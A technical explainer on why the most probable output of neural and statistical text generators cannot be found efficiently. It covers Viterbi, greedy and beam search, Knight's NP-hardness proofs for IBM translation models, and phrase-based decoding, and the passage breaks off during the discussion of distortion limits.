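# Why the most probable output of a neural text generator cannot be computed efficiently, and how beam search became the standard substitute

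## Background: what decoding is and when the best output can be found exactly

A neural text generator produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a special mark that ends the text. At each step, a neural network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Translation systems, summarisers and chat assistants commonly work this way. Decoding is the procedure that turns these probabilities into one piece of text, and its most natural aim is to return the most probable text.

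Let x stand for the input, such as a sentence to translate, and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the output, with the end mark as the last one. The tokens before any given position form the prefix. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given its prefix:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · … · p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

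A model that defines the probability of a text as this product is called autoregressive. No factor exceeds 1, so adding a token never raises the product. Programs usually add the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying the factors, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) do in their account of translation in *Speech and Language Processing*. This doesn't change the ranking of outputs, because a larger number has a larger logarithm.

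The decoding problem is then to find

y* = argmax p(y | x), over all complete strings y

where "argmax" means the y that makes the expression largest. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, define the complete strings as everything one can build from the vocabulary and close with the end mark. An unfinished prefix does not count, however probable it is. The winning string y* is the mode of the model's distribution.

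The probability of any one string is easy to compute, but there are too many strings to score them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the upper end of the range Jurafsky and Martin give as common, there are about 10⁹⁰ strings of 20 tokens.

### Where the name MAP comes from

This task is usually called MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding, a name that comes from an older kind of model. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation*, published in 1993 by Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues at IBM, bases French-to-English translation on the deliberate fiction that a French speaker first thinks of an English sentence e, which then turns into the French sentence f. Translating f means recovering e. This is the source-channel model, in which a source produces e and a noisy channel changes it into f. The word "decoding" fits because f is in effect a coded message.

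Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each candidate e once f is known:

Pr(e | f) = Pr(e) · Pr(f | e) / Pr(f)

Pr(e) is the prior, the probability of the English sentence before seeing the French. Pr(e | f) is the posterior, its probability after seeing the French. Pr(f) is the same for every candidate, so it can be ignored, and the best translation is the e that maximises Pr(e) · Pr(f | e). Brown and colleagues called this the "Fundamental Equation of Machine Translation", and called the task of finding that e the search problem.

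They also justified choosing the most probable e on the grounds that it minimises the chance of error. That is true if exactly one sentence is right and all others are equally wrong. This assumption is hard to reconcile with their remark on the same page that a sentence has many acceptable translations and the choice among them is largely a matter of taste.

Decoding with neural models is still called "MAP", although these models have no separate prior. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, note that a neural translation system computes p(y | x) directly, without Bayes' rule or a separate model of the target language, and that they use the term only by convention. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, do treat p(y | x) as a posterior, because x is observed. Brown and colleagues had considered modelling Pr(e | f) directly but decided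 against it, because their translation models spread most of their probability over strings that were not proper sentences, and they needed the prior to favour good English.

### Exact search when the state is small

For some models, finding the most probable output is easy. Knight (1999), in *Decoding Complexity in Word-Replacement Translation Models*, uses part-of-speech tagging as his standard case. A tagger labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. The source-channel version needs one table with the probability of each tag given the previous tag, and another with the probability of each word given its tag. The score of a tag sequence is the product of the table entries it uses.

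A sentence of m words with v possible tags for each word has vᵐ tag sequences, or roughly 10³⁴ for 20 words and 50 tags. But one can find the best sequence in about m · v² steps, or 50,000 in this example.

Less computation is needed because each new factor depends on the previous tag and on nothing earlier. The previous tag is the model's state, the information about the past that determines all future probabilities. A model with a small, bounded state is a Markov model, and one whose state is just the preceding item is a bigram model.

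To illustrate the method, suppose a language has three words (fish, watch, boats) and two tags (noun and verb). A sentence starts with a noun with probability 0.6 and with a verb with probability 0.4. A noun is followed by a verb with probability 0.7 and by another noun with probability 0.3. A verb is followed by a noun with probability 0.8 and by another verb with probability 0.2. A noun appears as "fish", "watch" or "boats" with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and a verb appears as the same words with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The task is to tag the sentence "fish watch boats", ignoring any factor for the end of the sentence.

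| Word | Its tag | Score if the previous tag is noun | Score if the previous tag is verb | Tag sequence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fish | noun | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 (start) | – | noun |
| fish | verb | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 (start) | – | verb |
| watch | noun | 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0108 | 0.20 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.0480 | verb noun |
| watch | verb | 0.12 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0336 | 0.20 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0160 | noun verb |
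| boats | noun | 0.0480 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0072 | 0.0336 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.0134 | noun verb noun |
| boats | verb | 0.0480 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0034 | 0.0336 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0007 | verb noun verb |

The highest-scoring sequence is noun verb noun, at 0.0134, and multiplying out all eight sequences confirms this. Its partial score was below the highest after the first word (0.12 against 0.20) and after the second (0.0336 against 0.0480). The method still kept it because it keeps the best partial sequence ending in each tag, and the higher-scoring one ended in a different tag both times.

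The method discards only partial outputs that cannot lead to the best complete output. At "watch" it drops noun noun (0.0108) and keeps verb noun (0.0480). Both end in a noun, so any given continuation multiplies both scores by the same number, and noun noun can never overtake verb noun. Merging two partial outputs in this way is called recombination, and each partial or complete output that a search holds is called a hypothesis. The general technique of exact search with one best hypothesis per state is called dynamic programming, and its form for sequences like this one is the Viterbi algorithm. It saves no computation on three words, but on 20 words with the same two tags it computes 78 scores instead of 1,048,576.

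The amount of computation grows quickly with the size of the state. If each tag depended on the two before it, Knight's 50 tags would give 2,500 states, and the work for 20 words would rise from 50,000 steps to about 2.5 million. Each further tag of memory multiplies the work by 50 again. If the state is the entire prefix, no two different hypotheses share a state, so dynamic programming has nothing to merge and must list every possibility. This is true of neural generators, because their next-token probabilities depend on everything written so far. Older translation systems faced a different obstacle, the need to reorder words.

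Even with such long-distance dependencies, a search can find the most probable output without scoring every candidate. A prefix's probability never rises as tokens are added, so the search can abandon any prefix that is already less probable than a complete output it has found. Welleck and colleagues cite searches that found translation models' most probable outputs this way. Jurafsky and Martin's conclusion that only exhaustive search can guarantee the best output is therefore slightly too strong, though no one can guarantee that a search with this shortcut will finish in a reasonable time.

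### Greedy search and beam search

The simplest substitute is greedy search, which repeatedly appends the most probable next token until it reaches the end mark. Jurafsky and Martin use a made-up model to show how it fails. The model's vocabulary is "yes", "ok" and the end mark, and their probabilities as the first token are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. After "yes", the probabilities are 0.4 for "yes", 0.3 for "ok" and 0.3 for the end mark. After "ok", they are 0.2 for "yes", 0.7 for "ok" and 0.1 for the end mark. After any two words, the end mark has probability 1.

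Greedy search chooses "yes" twice and returns a string with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The most probable string is "ok ok", with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Greedy search misses this string because "yes" is more probable than "ok" at the first step, and the algorithm cannot revise a choice.

Beam search delays the decision by keeping a fixed number of hypotheses, k, called the beam width. At each step it extends each hypothesis by every possible token, scores the results by their probability so far, and keeps the best k. Greedy search is the case k = 1. With k = 2, the search in the example above holds both "yes" (0.5) and "ok" (0.4) after one step. Their extensions have these scores: "ok ok" 0.28, "yes yes" 0.20, "yes ok" 0.15, "yes" plus the end mark 0.15, "ok yes" 0.08, and "ok" plus the end mark 0.04. The search keeps the top two, both of which end at the next step, and returns "ok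 ok".

In other cases, a wider beam can still miss the most probable string. Suppose three first tokens have probabilities 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Each of the first two is followed by three equally likely endings, while the third has only one possible ending. A beam of width 2 drops the third token immediately and returns a string with probability 0.12, although the best string has probability 0.30. Similar examples can be constructed for any fixed width. Beam search can discard the beginning of the most probable string because it compares hypotheses with different states and different possible continuations, whereas dynamic programming drops a hypothesis only when another with the same state has a higher probability.

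Beam search needs a small and predictable amount of computation. Jurafsky and Martin give 5 to 10 as the usual beam widths for translation. With a width of 5, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 steps, beam search scores at most 3.2 million extensions, while an exhaustive search would have to score about 10⁹⁰ strings.

Beam search comes from speech recognition. Jurafsky and Martin credit it to Bruce Lowerre, whose doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes a program that follows only a few of the best paths in parallel. Harpy grew out of two earlier recognisers at Carnegie Mellon University, one of which, Dragon, used the same method as the tagging example. In a first-hand account, *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy (1977) reports that Dragon searched every path through a Markov network and found the best one overall. Dragon made errors in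 51% of sentences, compared with 69% for its predecessor Hearsay-I, but was five to ten times slower.

Harpy also worked on a finite network, but at each decision point it kept only "a beam of near-miss alternatives around the best path". On a task with 1,011 words it got 3% of words wrong and misunderstood 5% of utterances, within the 10% limit that the research programme had set in 1971, and it ran about ten times faster than the programme required. These results were not due to beam search alone, since Lowerre also compressed the network and cut speech into longer segments. He chose beam search for speed even though an exact method existed, whereas neural text generators have no comparable exact method.

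### Errors, scores and hardness

A decoder may return a bad text because of an error in the search or in the model. Germann, Jahr and colleagues (2004), in *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation*, define a search error as a case in which the decoder returns one string although another has a higher probability. "Yes yes" in the example above is a search error. Such errors are hard to detect because proving one requires finding a more probable string. A model error is a case in which the model gives a bad output a higher probability than a good one. Better search fixes search errors but not model errors, and it can even expose model errors. If the mode is a bad text, a less thorough search may miss it and return something better.

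Much of the research on decoding judges translations by BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced in *Bleu* (2002). BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a system's output also occur in human reference translations, with a penalty for output that is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, or from 0 to 1 in some papers. A correct translation can score badly if its wording differs from the references. The probability p(y | x) does not depend on BLEU, so a search that finds more probable translations may well lower the BLEU score.

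A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that exact MAP decoding is NP-hard for autoregressive models as a class. Such results concern the worst case. Knight, who proved one for translation, warned that his probability tables were artificial and that real ones might allow faster exact search.

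## The 1990s to 2001: word-based translation and the first hardness proof

*A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) described an early IBM system built on the source-channel model. Its language model, which supplies Pr(e), was a bigram model over English words. Its translation model, which supplies Pr(f | e), used three tables. The first held the probability of each French word as a translation of each English word. The second held fertilities, the number of French words that an English word produces. For example, "not" usually has fertility 2 because it becomes "ne" and "pas". The third, the distortion table, held the probabilities of positions in the French sentence, which allowed words to change order between the languages.

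Brown and colleagues suggested viewing the translation model as a source of English words and the language model as a way to order them. They tested the ordering separately by splitting English sentences into words and searching for the most probable arrangement under a trigram model, in which each word's probability depends on the previous two words. For 38 sentences of up to ten words, the most probable order was the original in 24 cases and preserved the meaning in another 8. They left out longer sentences because the number of arrangements grows too fast. Ten different words have about 3.6 million orders, and 20 have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

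To translate, they used a stack search, which keeps a list of partial hypotheses and repeatedly extends the most promising ones, but is not guaranteed to find the best translation. On 73 French sentences, with an English vocabulary of 1,000 words, 48% of the outputs were reasonable translations. In their 1993 paper, they left the search problem for a later article. According to Tillmann and Ney (2003), in *Word Reordering and a Dynamic Programming Beam Search Algorithm*, no paper described IBM's decoder in detail, which appeared only in a patent.

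### Knight's theorem

Knight showed in 1999 that an efficient exact decoder is unlikely to exist even for Model 1, the simplest of the five translation models in the 1993 paper. Model 1 has no fertility or distortion tables. Given an English sentence of l words, it picks a French length m with probability ε(m | l). For each French position it then picks one of the l English words at random and translates it using a table s. Adding up all the ways to produce f gives

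P(f | e) = ε(m | l) · (1/lᵐ) · ∏ⱼ ∑ᵢ s(fⱼ | eᵢ)

where j runs over the French words and i over the English words. There are lᵐ ways to link the French words to English ones, but the formula needs only l · m table entries. Scoring one candidate is therefore fast. One might hope for a similar shortcut in the search over candidates, where trying every English sentence of up to 2m words from a vocabulary of v takes on the order of m² · v²ᵐ steps.

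To rule this out (unless P = NP), Knight studied a yes-or-no question: given f, the tables and a threshold k, is there an English sentence of at most 2m words for which P(e) · P(f | e) exceeds k? A program that finds the best translation can answer this by comparing that translation's score with k, so finding the best translation is at least as hard. Knight proved the question NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and one can check a proposed solution quickly.

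Knight's proof uses reductions, which are fast procedures that turn every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If a problem already known to be NP-complete reduces to decoding, a fast decoder would also solve that problem quickly. Knight gave two reductions. Either would prove the theorem, but they show different reasons why decoding is hard.

### Word order as a Hamilton circuit

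A directed graph is a set of points, or vertices, with one-way edges between some of them. The Hamilton circuit problem asks whether some route along the edges visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. For a graph with vertices 0 to n, Knight creates French words f₁ to fₙ and English words e₁ to eₙ, one of each for every vertex except 0. Vertex 0 becomes e₀, the sentence boundary. The tables are as follows:

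- s(fⱼ | eᵢ) is 1 if i = j, and 0 otherwise.
- ε(m | l) is 1 if l = m, and 0 otherwise.
- b(eⱼ | eᵢ), the bigram probability of eⱼ after eᵢ, is 1/n if the graph has an edge from i to j, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold k is 0, and the sentence to translate is f₁ f₂ … fₙ.

In an example with n = 3, the graph has the edges 0→1, 0→2, 1→2, 1→3, 2→0 and 3→2, and the French sentence is f₁ f₂ f₃. A translation with non-zero probability must have three words, and each French word can come from only one English word. The translation must therefore contain e₁, e₂ and e₃ once each, and only their order remains to be chosen.

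The order e₁ e₃ e₂ corresponds to the circuit 0, 1, 3, 2, 0. All four steps follow edges, so its language-model probability is

b(e₁ | e₀) · b(e₃ | e₁) · b(e₂ | e₃) · b(e₀ | e₂) = (1/3)⁴ = 1/81

The other five orders have probability 0 because each uses at least one missing edge. The order e₁ e₂ e₃, for instance, needs an edge from 2 to 3. The translation probability P(f | e) is 1/27 for e₁ e₃ e₂, since each sum in the formula is 1 and 1/lᵐ is 1/27. Knight gives it as 1, but the proof depends only on whether the score is zero. The full score is 1/2,187, so the answer to the decoding question is yes, and the word order gives the circuit. Without the edge 3→2, all six orders would score 0 and the answer would be no.

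Because k is 0, the reduction proves that even deciding whether any translation has a non-zero probability is hard, not just finding the best one.

If the permitted word pairs have different probabilities, ordering the words becomes a travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Each word is a city, and the distance from one word to the next is the negative logarithm of the bigram probability, so the shortest tour is the most probable order.

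### Word choice as a set cover

Decoding remains hard even if every word order is equally good. Knight shows this with the minimum set cover problem, which asks whether n or fewer sets from a given collection together contain every element of a set S. He creates an English word for each set and a French word for each element. Each English word can produce the French words for the elements in its set, all with equal probability, and no others. Every bigram has the same probability, the length table rules out English sentences of more than n words, and the threshold is again 0.

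Suppose S contains the numbers 1 to 6, the available sets are A = {1, 2, 3}, B = {4, 5, 6} and C = {2, 3, 5, 6}, and n is 2. The sentence "A B" can produce all six French words, so its score is above zero. "A C" cannot produce the word for 4, so one factor in the Model 1 formula is zero, which makes the whole product zero. "B C" also scores zero because it cannot produce the word for 1. A decoder that began with C, because C can produce the most French words, would then need both A and B, which would exceed the limit of two.

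In ordinary translation, this corresponds to overlapping entries in a bilingual dictionary. Many sets of English words can account for the same French sentence, and the language model may give short sentences higher probability, so the decoder has to find a small set. Knight attributes word order mainly to the language model and word choice mainly to the translation model, but stresses that the complexity comes from their interaction.

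### Why a Markov language model does not help

Tagging also used a bigram model, but dynamic programming solved it quickly because a tagger takes the words in their given order and assigns one tag to each. A translator can take the French words in any order, so it must keep track of which ones it has already translated. This set of translated words is part of the state, and a sentence of J words has 2ᴶ such sets.

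Tillmann and Ney adapt a dynamic-programming method that Held and Karp published for the travelling-salesman problem in 1962. In a simplified model that pairs each French word with one English word, the search can merge partial translations that share the same last two English words, the same set of translated French positions and the same most recently translated position. Its running time is proportional to E³ · J² · 2ᴶ, where E is the size of the English vocabulary and J is the number of French words. A 20-word French sentence has about a million sets of positions, far fewer than the 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders in which its words could be translated, but each additional word doubles the number of sets.

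The trigram language model contributes the factor E³, which does not grow with sentence length. The exponential factor arises because the French words can be translated in any order, and a suitable limit on reordering makes the search polynomial. In later systems that use recurrent networks, the hardness comes instead from the model that predicts the next word.

IBM's Models 3 to 5, which include fertilities, gave better translations than Model 1 but are harder in another way. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Machine Translation* (Udupa and Maji, 2006) distinguishes two decoding tasks for them. Relaxed decoding, the usual task in practice, means finding the most probable pair of translation and alignment, where an alignment links each French word to the English word that produced it. Exact decoding means finding the translation with the highest total probability over all its alignments.

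They prove that relaxed decoding is NP-hard even when the language model gives every sentence the same probability. Their proof also starts from set cover, but it does not require a limit on sentence length. Instead, they choose fertilities so that each English word halves the score, however many French words it produces. The best translation is then the one with the fewest English words.

Exact decoding is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof uses a language model that allows only two English sentences. To find the more probable one, a decoder must determine which has more valid alignments with the French, and this comparison is itself #P-hard. The difficulty here comes from scoring a translation, which is easy for Model 1 and for neural generators.

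### How decoders coped

Knight's proof concerns the worst case, and he noted that people often solve travelling-salesman problems well in practice. Programs could often find a tour within 2% of the shortest, and researchers had found an optimal tour of more than 13,000 American cities. He added that finding this optimal tour relied on two properties that word ordering lacks: distances were the same in both directions, and a detour through a third city was never shorter than the direct route.

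Two years later, *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2001) used the analogy in the opposite direction, turning translation into a kind of travelling-salesman problem. Each French word is a city with ten hotels, one for each of the word's ten most likely English translations. If one English word accounts for several French words, its hotel lies on the border of their cities, and a stay there counts as a visit to all of them. The distances are negative logarithms of Model 4 and bigram probabilities, so the shortest tour is the most probable translation with its alignment. A general-purpose solver finds this tour by integer programming, which minimises a sum subject to linear constraints on whole-number variables. A six-word sentence gave about 80 hotels and 3,500 possible journeys between them. The number of constraints that prevent disconnected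 tours grows exponentially with the number of cities.

They compared this optimal decoder with two faster ones. The stack decoder kept a separate list of hypotheses for each set of translated French words, so hypotheses competed only with others covering the same words. The "greedy" decoder began with a complete word-for-word translation, whereas greedy search in neural generation builds its output token by token. The decoder then repeatedly made the change that raised the probability most, such as replacing a word or swapping two segments, until no change helped. For one French sentence, it examined 77,421 possibilities and went from "Well heard, it talking a beautiful victory" to "Quite naturally, he talks about a great victory".

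The test set had 505 sentences, 101 each of 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20 words. The optimal decoder ran only on the 6- and 8-word sentences. A human judge marked a translation as perfect if it gave the full meaning in flawless English. In the table, a pure model error means the decoder found the most probable translation, but it was not perfect.

| French words | Decoder | Seconds per sentence | Search errors | Search errors that lost a perfect translation | Search errors that gained one | Pure model errors |
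|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | optimal | 47.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| 6 | stack | 0.79 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| 6 | greedy | 0.07 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 45 |
| 8 | optimal | 499.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 74 |
| 8 | stack | 5.67 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 57 |
| 8 | greedy | 2.66 | 43 | 4 | 5 | 38 |

Making the French sentence two words longer made the optimal decoder about ten times slower, and the extra time improved the translations very little. The greedy decoder made 61 search errors on these 202 sentences, but only 9 of them replaced a perfect translation with an imperfect one, and 7 replaced an imperfect translation with a perfect one. In most of the other cases, both translations were imperfect. Germann and colleagues concluded that significant improvement would have to come from better models.

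Their results with a trigram language model support this. With trigrams, the stack decoder produced 42 imperfect translations of six-word sentences and 59 of eight-word sentences. The optimal decoder, which could handle only bigrams, produced 57 and 74. But the stack decoder took over 2,000 seconds for each 15-word sentence. A greedy decoder limited to one second per sentence could still translate 20-word sentences, though 93 of its 101 translations were imperfect.

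A\* search offered another way to find the exact answer. It multiplies each hypothesis's score so far by an estimate of the best possible score for the rest, and always extends the hypothesis with the highest product. If the estimate is never too low, the first complete hypothesis to rank highest is the most probable one. Och, Ueffing and Ney (2001), in *An Efficient A\* Search Algorithm for Statistical Machine Translation*, built such estimates for Model 4 from the best available probabilities for each untranslated word. They kept at most 12 translations per word and restricted reordering, so the result was guaranteed to be the most probable only among the translations those limits allowed.

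With room for a million hypotheses, A* finished 12% of 12-word sentences without an estimate and 36% with the best estimate that preserved the guarantee. Estimates learned during a first pass raised this to 84% but removed the guarantee, although no search errors occurred in the tests. A* with these estimates took 394 seconds per 12-word sentence. The beam search used for comparison kept every hypothesis that scored close enough to the best one, rather than a fixed number. At its widest setting, it took 26 seconds per 12-word sentence and made search errors in 4% of them.

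On sentences of 6 to 12 words, A* and the widest beam had the same word error rate, 68.68%. This measure counts the word changes needed to turn the output into a reference translation. The narrowest beam made search errors in 26% to 50% of sentences, depending on length, but its word error rate was only about one percentage point higher. Och and colleagues called beam search "the method of choice in practice". They valued A* mainly because it helped developers tell whether the model or the search had caused a bad translation, which was otherwise hard to do.

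Exact decoding later proved more practical than these experiments suggested. Riedel and Clarke (2009), in *Revisiting Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation IBM Model 4*, returned to the integer program but initially left out the exponentially many constraints against disconnected tours. Whenever a solution contained such tours, they added the violated constraints and ran the solver again. This took four to six rounds on average. They solved about 90% of their test sentences, which had up to 30 words in French and 25 in German, in under a minute on average. The model still used bigrams and ten translations per word.

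ReWrite, the leading approximate decoder for Model 4, had found the most probable translation for only 40% of the solved French sentences and 29% of the German ones. Exact search raised the BLEU score from 21.7 to 22.6 for French and from 16.1 to 16.7 for German.

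## 2003 to 2014: beam search in phrase-based translation

Word-by-word translation handles expressions such as the German "es gibt" poorly, because it literally means "it gives" but corresponds to "there is". Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, therefore built a system that translates whole phrases. A phrase here is any run of consecutive words, even if it is not a grammatical unit. A phrase table lists each phrase's possible translations and their probabilities. In German-to-English tests, the system had higher BLEU scores than IBM Model 4 with Germann and colleagues' greedy decoder at every training size from 10,000 to 320,000 sentence pairs.

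The system's decoder used a form of beam search that later programs made standard. *Pharaoh* (Koehn, 2004) described a freely available decoder of this kind. Moses, developed mainly by Hieu Hoang and Philipp Koehn at the University of Edinburgh, followed in 2007. Koehn's *MOSES Statistical Machine Translation System User Manual and Code Guide* calls it "the de facto benchmark for research in the field".

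### How the system scores a translation

A phrase-based system divides the source sentence into phrases, translates each one and puts the results in some order. The record of all these choices is a derivation. If the k-th phrase of the translation covers source words sₖ to tₖ, the score of the derivation is

score = LM(e) + ∑ₖ g(pₖ) + η · ∑ₖ |tₖ + 1 − sₖ₊₁|

LM(e) is the logarithm of the translation's probability under an n-gram language model, in which each word depends on the previous n − 1 words. g(pₖ) is the phrase-table score of the k-th phrase pair. The last sum measures reordering, or distortion. Each term is 0 when the next phrase starts right after the previous one in the source sentence, and it grows with the length of the jump. The constant η is negative, so long jumps lower the score.

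Koehn and colleagues derived their score from the source-channel model and added a factor that favoured longer output. Later systems gave each part of the score a weight. According to Moore and Quirk, in *Faster Beam-Search Decoding for Phrasal Statistical Machine Translation*, developers tuned these weights to get the best output from the decoder itself, usually as measured by BLEU. The weighted total is no longer a true probability. The decoder looks for the highest-scoring derivation and, like relaxed decoding for the IBM models, does not add up the different derivations of the same sentence.

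If phrases can move freely, finding the best derivation is NP-hard, because Knight's word-based problem is a special case.

### Building the translation from left to right

In *Statistical Machine Translation*, a lecture on decoding, Koehn shows the decoder Pharaoh translating "das ist ein kleines haus" ("this is a small house"). Pharaoh first looks up every phrase of the sentence that appears in the phrase table. This gives 12 translation options, including "the", "it" and "this" for "das", and "it is" and "this is" for "das ist".

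A hypothesis consists of the target words chosen so far, their score and a coverage vector, which has one bit for each source word. The search starts from an empty hypothesis with coverage 00000. To extend a hypothesis, the decoder picks an option whose source words are all untranslated, appends its target words and sets the matching bits to 1. Adding "this is" to the empty hypothesis gives coverage 11000. The decoder builds the translation from left to right but can translate the source phrases in any order.

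The decoder sorts hypotheses into lists, called stacks, by the number of source words they cover. It extends everything in stack 0, then everything in stack 1, and so on. Translating a one-word source phrase moves a hypothesis up one stack, and translating a two-word phrase moves it up two, so each stack is complete before the decoder extends it. The decoder outputs the best hypothesis in the last stack.

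For a 20-word sentence, Pharaoh uses 21 stacks, while Germann and colleagues' stack decoder uses up to about a million lists. The drawback is that hypotheses covering different parts of the sentence compete for places in the same stack.

### When two hypotheses can merge

Pharaoh can produce "this is" in two ways. It can translate "das ist" as one phrase, which has probability 0.8 in the phrase table, or translate "das" as "this" (0.1) and then "ist" as "is" (1.0). All scores in Koehn's example are natural logarithms.

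| Part of the score | "this is" as one phrase | "this", then "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase table | −0.22 | −2.30 |
| Language model, "this" at the start | −3.06 | −3.06 |
| Language model, "is" after "this" | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Distortion | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −4.26 | −6.34 |

The decoder merges the two hypotheses and keeps the one with a score of −4.26. The best continuation, "a small house", adds −24.66 to either hypothesis, for a total of −28.92 or −31.00.

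Moore and Quirk list three conditions for recombination in Pharaoh, which uses a trigram model:

- The same source words are already translated, so the same options remain.
- The last two target words are the same, so the language model gives the same probabilities to whatever comes next.
- The last source phrase ends at the same position, so the next jump has the same length.

Koehn (2018) explains in *Machine Translation* that an n-gram model requires the last n − 1 target words to match. These words, the coverage vector and the end position make up the state.

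The decoder can drop one of two partial translations even when their earlier words differ. In another of Koehn's examples, "Mary did not give" (probability 0.092) and "Joe did not give" (0.017) cover the same source words and end in the same two words, so the decoder drops the less probable one. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so the first name no longer affects its predictions, but it would still affect a neural model's.

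Recombination makes exact search possible for very short sentences. In one run on the five-word German sentence, Koehn set no threshold and allowed 1,000 hypotheses per stack. The decoder merged 1,306 hypotheses, added 634 to the stacks and never had to discard one for a low score. For longer sentences, it remains impractical. Zens and Ney, in *Improvements in Dynamic Programming Beam Search for Phrase-based Statistical Machine Translation*, give the running time of the exact dynamic program as

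O(J · L · E · Vⁿ⁻¹ · 2ᴶ)

where J is the length of the source sentence, L the maximum phrase length, E the number of translations per phrase and V the size of the target vocabulary. Phrases thus leave the factor 2ᴶ from word-based translation in place.

### Pruning and estimates of future cost

To keep the search fast, the decoder also prunes each stack in two ways. Histogram pruning keeps a fixed number of hypotheses, such as the best 100. Threshold pruning drops any hypothesis whose probability is below a given fraction of the highest in its stack. Koehn calls pruning "risky", unlike recombination, which he calls "risk free".

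Comparing hypotheses by their scores so far would favour those that start with the easy parts of a sentence. In Koehn's Spanish example, "Maria no dio una bofetada a la bruja verde" ("Mary did not slap the green witch"), one hypothesis translates "Maria no" as "Mary did not" with probability 0.154. Another translates "a la" as "the" with probability 0.354. Both cover two source words, but the second scores higher only because it has not yet translated the harder words.

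The decoder therefore adds an estimate of the score for the untranslated words, known as the future cost. Koehn and colleagues computed it in three steps:

1. For each translation option, they added its phrase score to an approximate language-model score. The words before the phrase are unknown at this stage, so the first word gets its unigram probability (its probability without context), the second its bigram probability, and later words their trigram probabilities.
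2. For each run of consecutive source words, they found the best combination of options by dynamic programming. A sentence of J words has J(J + 1)/2 such runs, or 15 for five words.
3. During the search, they looked up each untranslated run in this table and added the results. They left out future distortion.

In the German example, "this is" has a score of −4.26, and the estimate for "ein kleines haus" is −24.50, for a total of −28.76. Another hypothesis in the same stack first translates "ein" as "a", then goes back to translate "das" as "this". Its score is −20.65 and its estimate is −23.91, for a total of −44.56. Pharaoh's threshold of 0.00001 allows a difference of about 11.5 in logarithms, so the decoder drops this hypothesis.

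The estimate resembles the one in A\* search but carries no guarantee, because it can be too low. For the whole German sentence it is −34.71, but the best translation scores −28.92. Most of the difference comes from "das ist", because the estimate does not account for how common "this" and "it" are at the start of a sentence.

Even so, the estimate saves much work. In Chinese-to-English tests in 2008, Zens and Ney needed about 16,000 hypotheses without an estimate to match the BLEU score they reached with 64 hypotheses and a good estimate. Their best estimate included future distortion. Moore and Quirk had added this to Pharaoh's method in 2007, after noticing that a hypothesis could skip a word early on and be penalized for the long jump back only when it returned. With their change, the decoder reached its highest BLEU score in 34 milliseconds per word instead of 106, with at most 10 hypotheses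 per stack instead of 75. By also rejecting unpromising extensions before computing their full scores, they cut the time to 9 milliseconds.

Zens and Ney also tested whether the places in a stack were better used for different word orders or for different word choices. They set separate limits on the number of coverage vectors per stack and the number of hypotheses per coverage vector. Keeping more than 16 hypotheses per coverage vector brought no improvement, and 4 were often enough. Raising the number of coverage vectors to 64 had a much larger effect on BLEU. In practice, then, most of the difficulty lay in word order, at least for Chinese and English.

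Koehn and colleagues found in 2003 that a beam of 100 was enough and that larger beams changed few translations. Their decoder translated 1,755 sentences of 5 to 15 words in about ten minutes, or about a third of a second per sentence. Its running time was proportional to the beam size and to the square of the sentence length, because longer sentences have both more stacks and more options for extending each hypothesis. Sokolov (2015), in *Statistical Machine Translation*, notes that limiting the length of jumps, usually to between 5 and 8 words, makes the running time linear in sentence length.

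### The distortion limit and the gap constraint

A distortion limit d forbids any jump whose length, |tₖ + 1 − sₖ₊₁|, is more than d. The master's thesis *Exact Decoding of Phrase-Based Translation Models through Lagrangian Relaxation* (Chang, 2012) gives an example with six source words. The English translation "this must also be our concern" covers them in the order 1–2, 5, 6, 3–4. The jump from word 2 to word 5 has length 2, the step from 5 to 6 has length 0, and the jump back from 6 to 3 has length 4. This translation is therefore allowed only if d is at least 4.

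The reordering limit improved translation quality as well as speed. In Moore and Quirk's informal tests, quality fell markedly when they set the limit above 5. Koehn attributes this to the weak reordering models of the time. Without the limit, the highest-scoring derivation was more likely to have bad word order, a model error.

A fixed limit on the distance between consecutive phrases does not remove the exponential factor from the exact dynamic program, because a derivation can still leave many gaps behind and return to them later in a series of short jumps. In 2017, Chang and Collins proved this in *A Polynomial-Time Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Phrase-Based Decoding* by constructing a sentence that, apart from its start and end marks, consists of four-word blocks. In each block, the phrase table allows the third and fourth words to be translated either together or separately.

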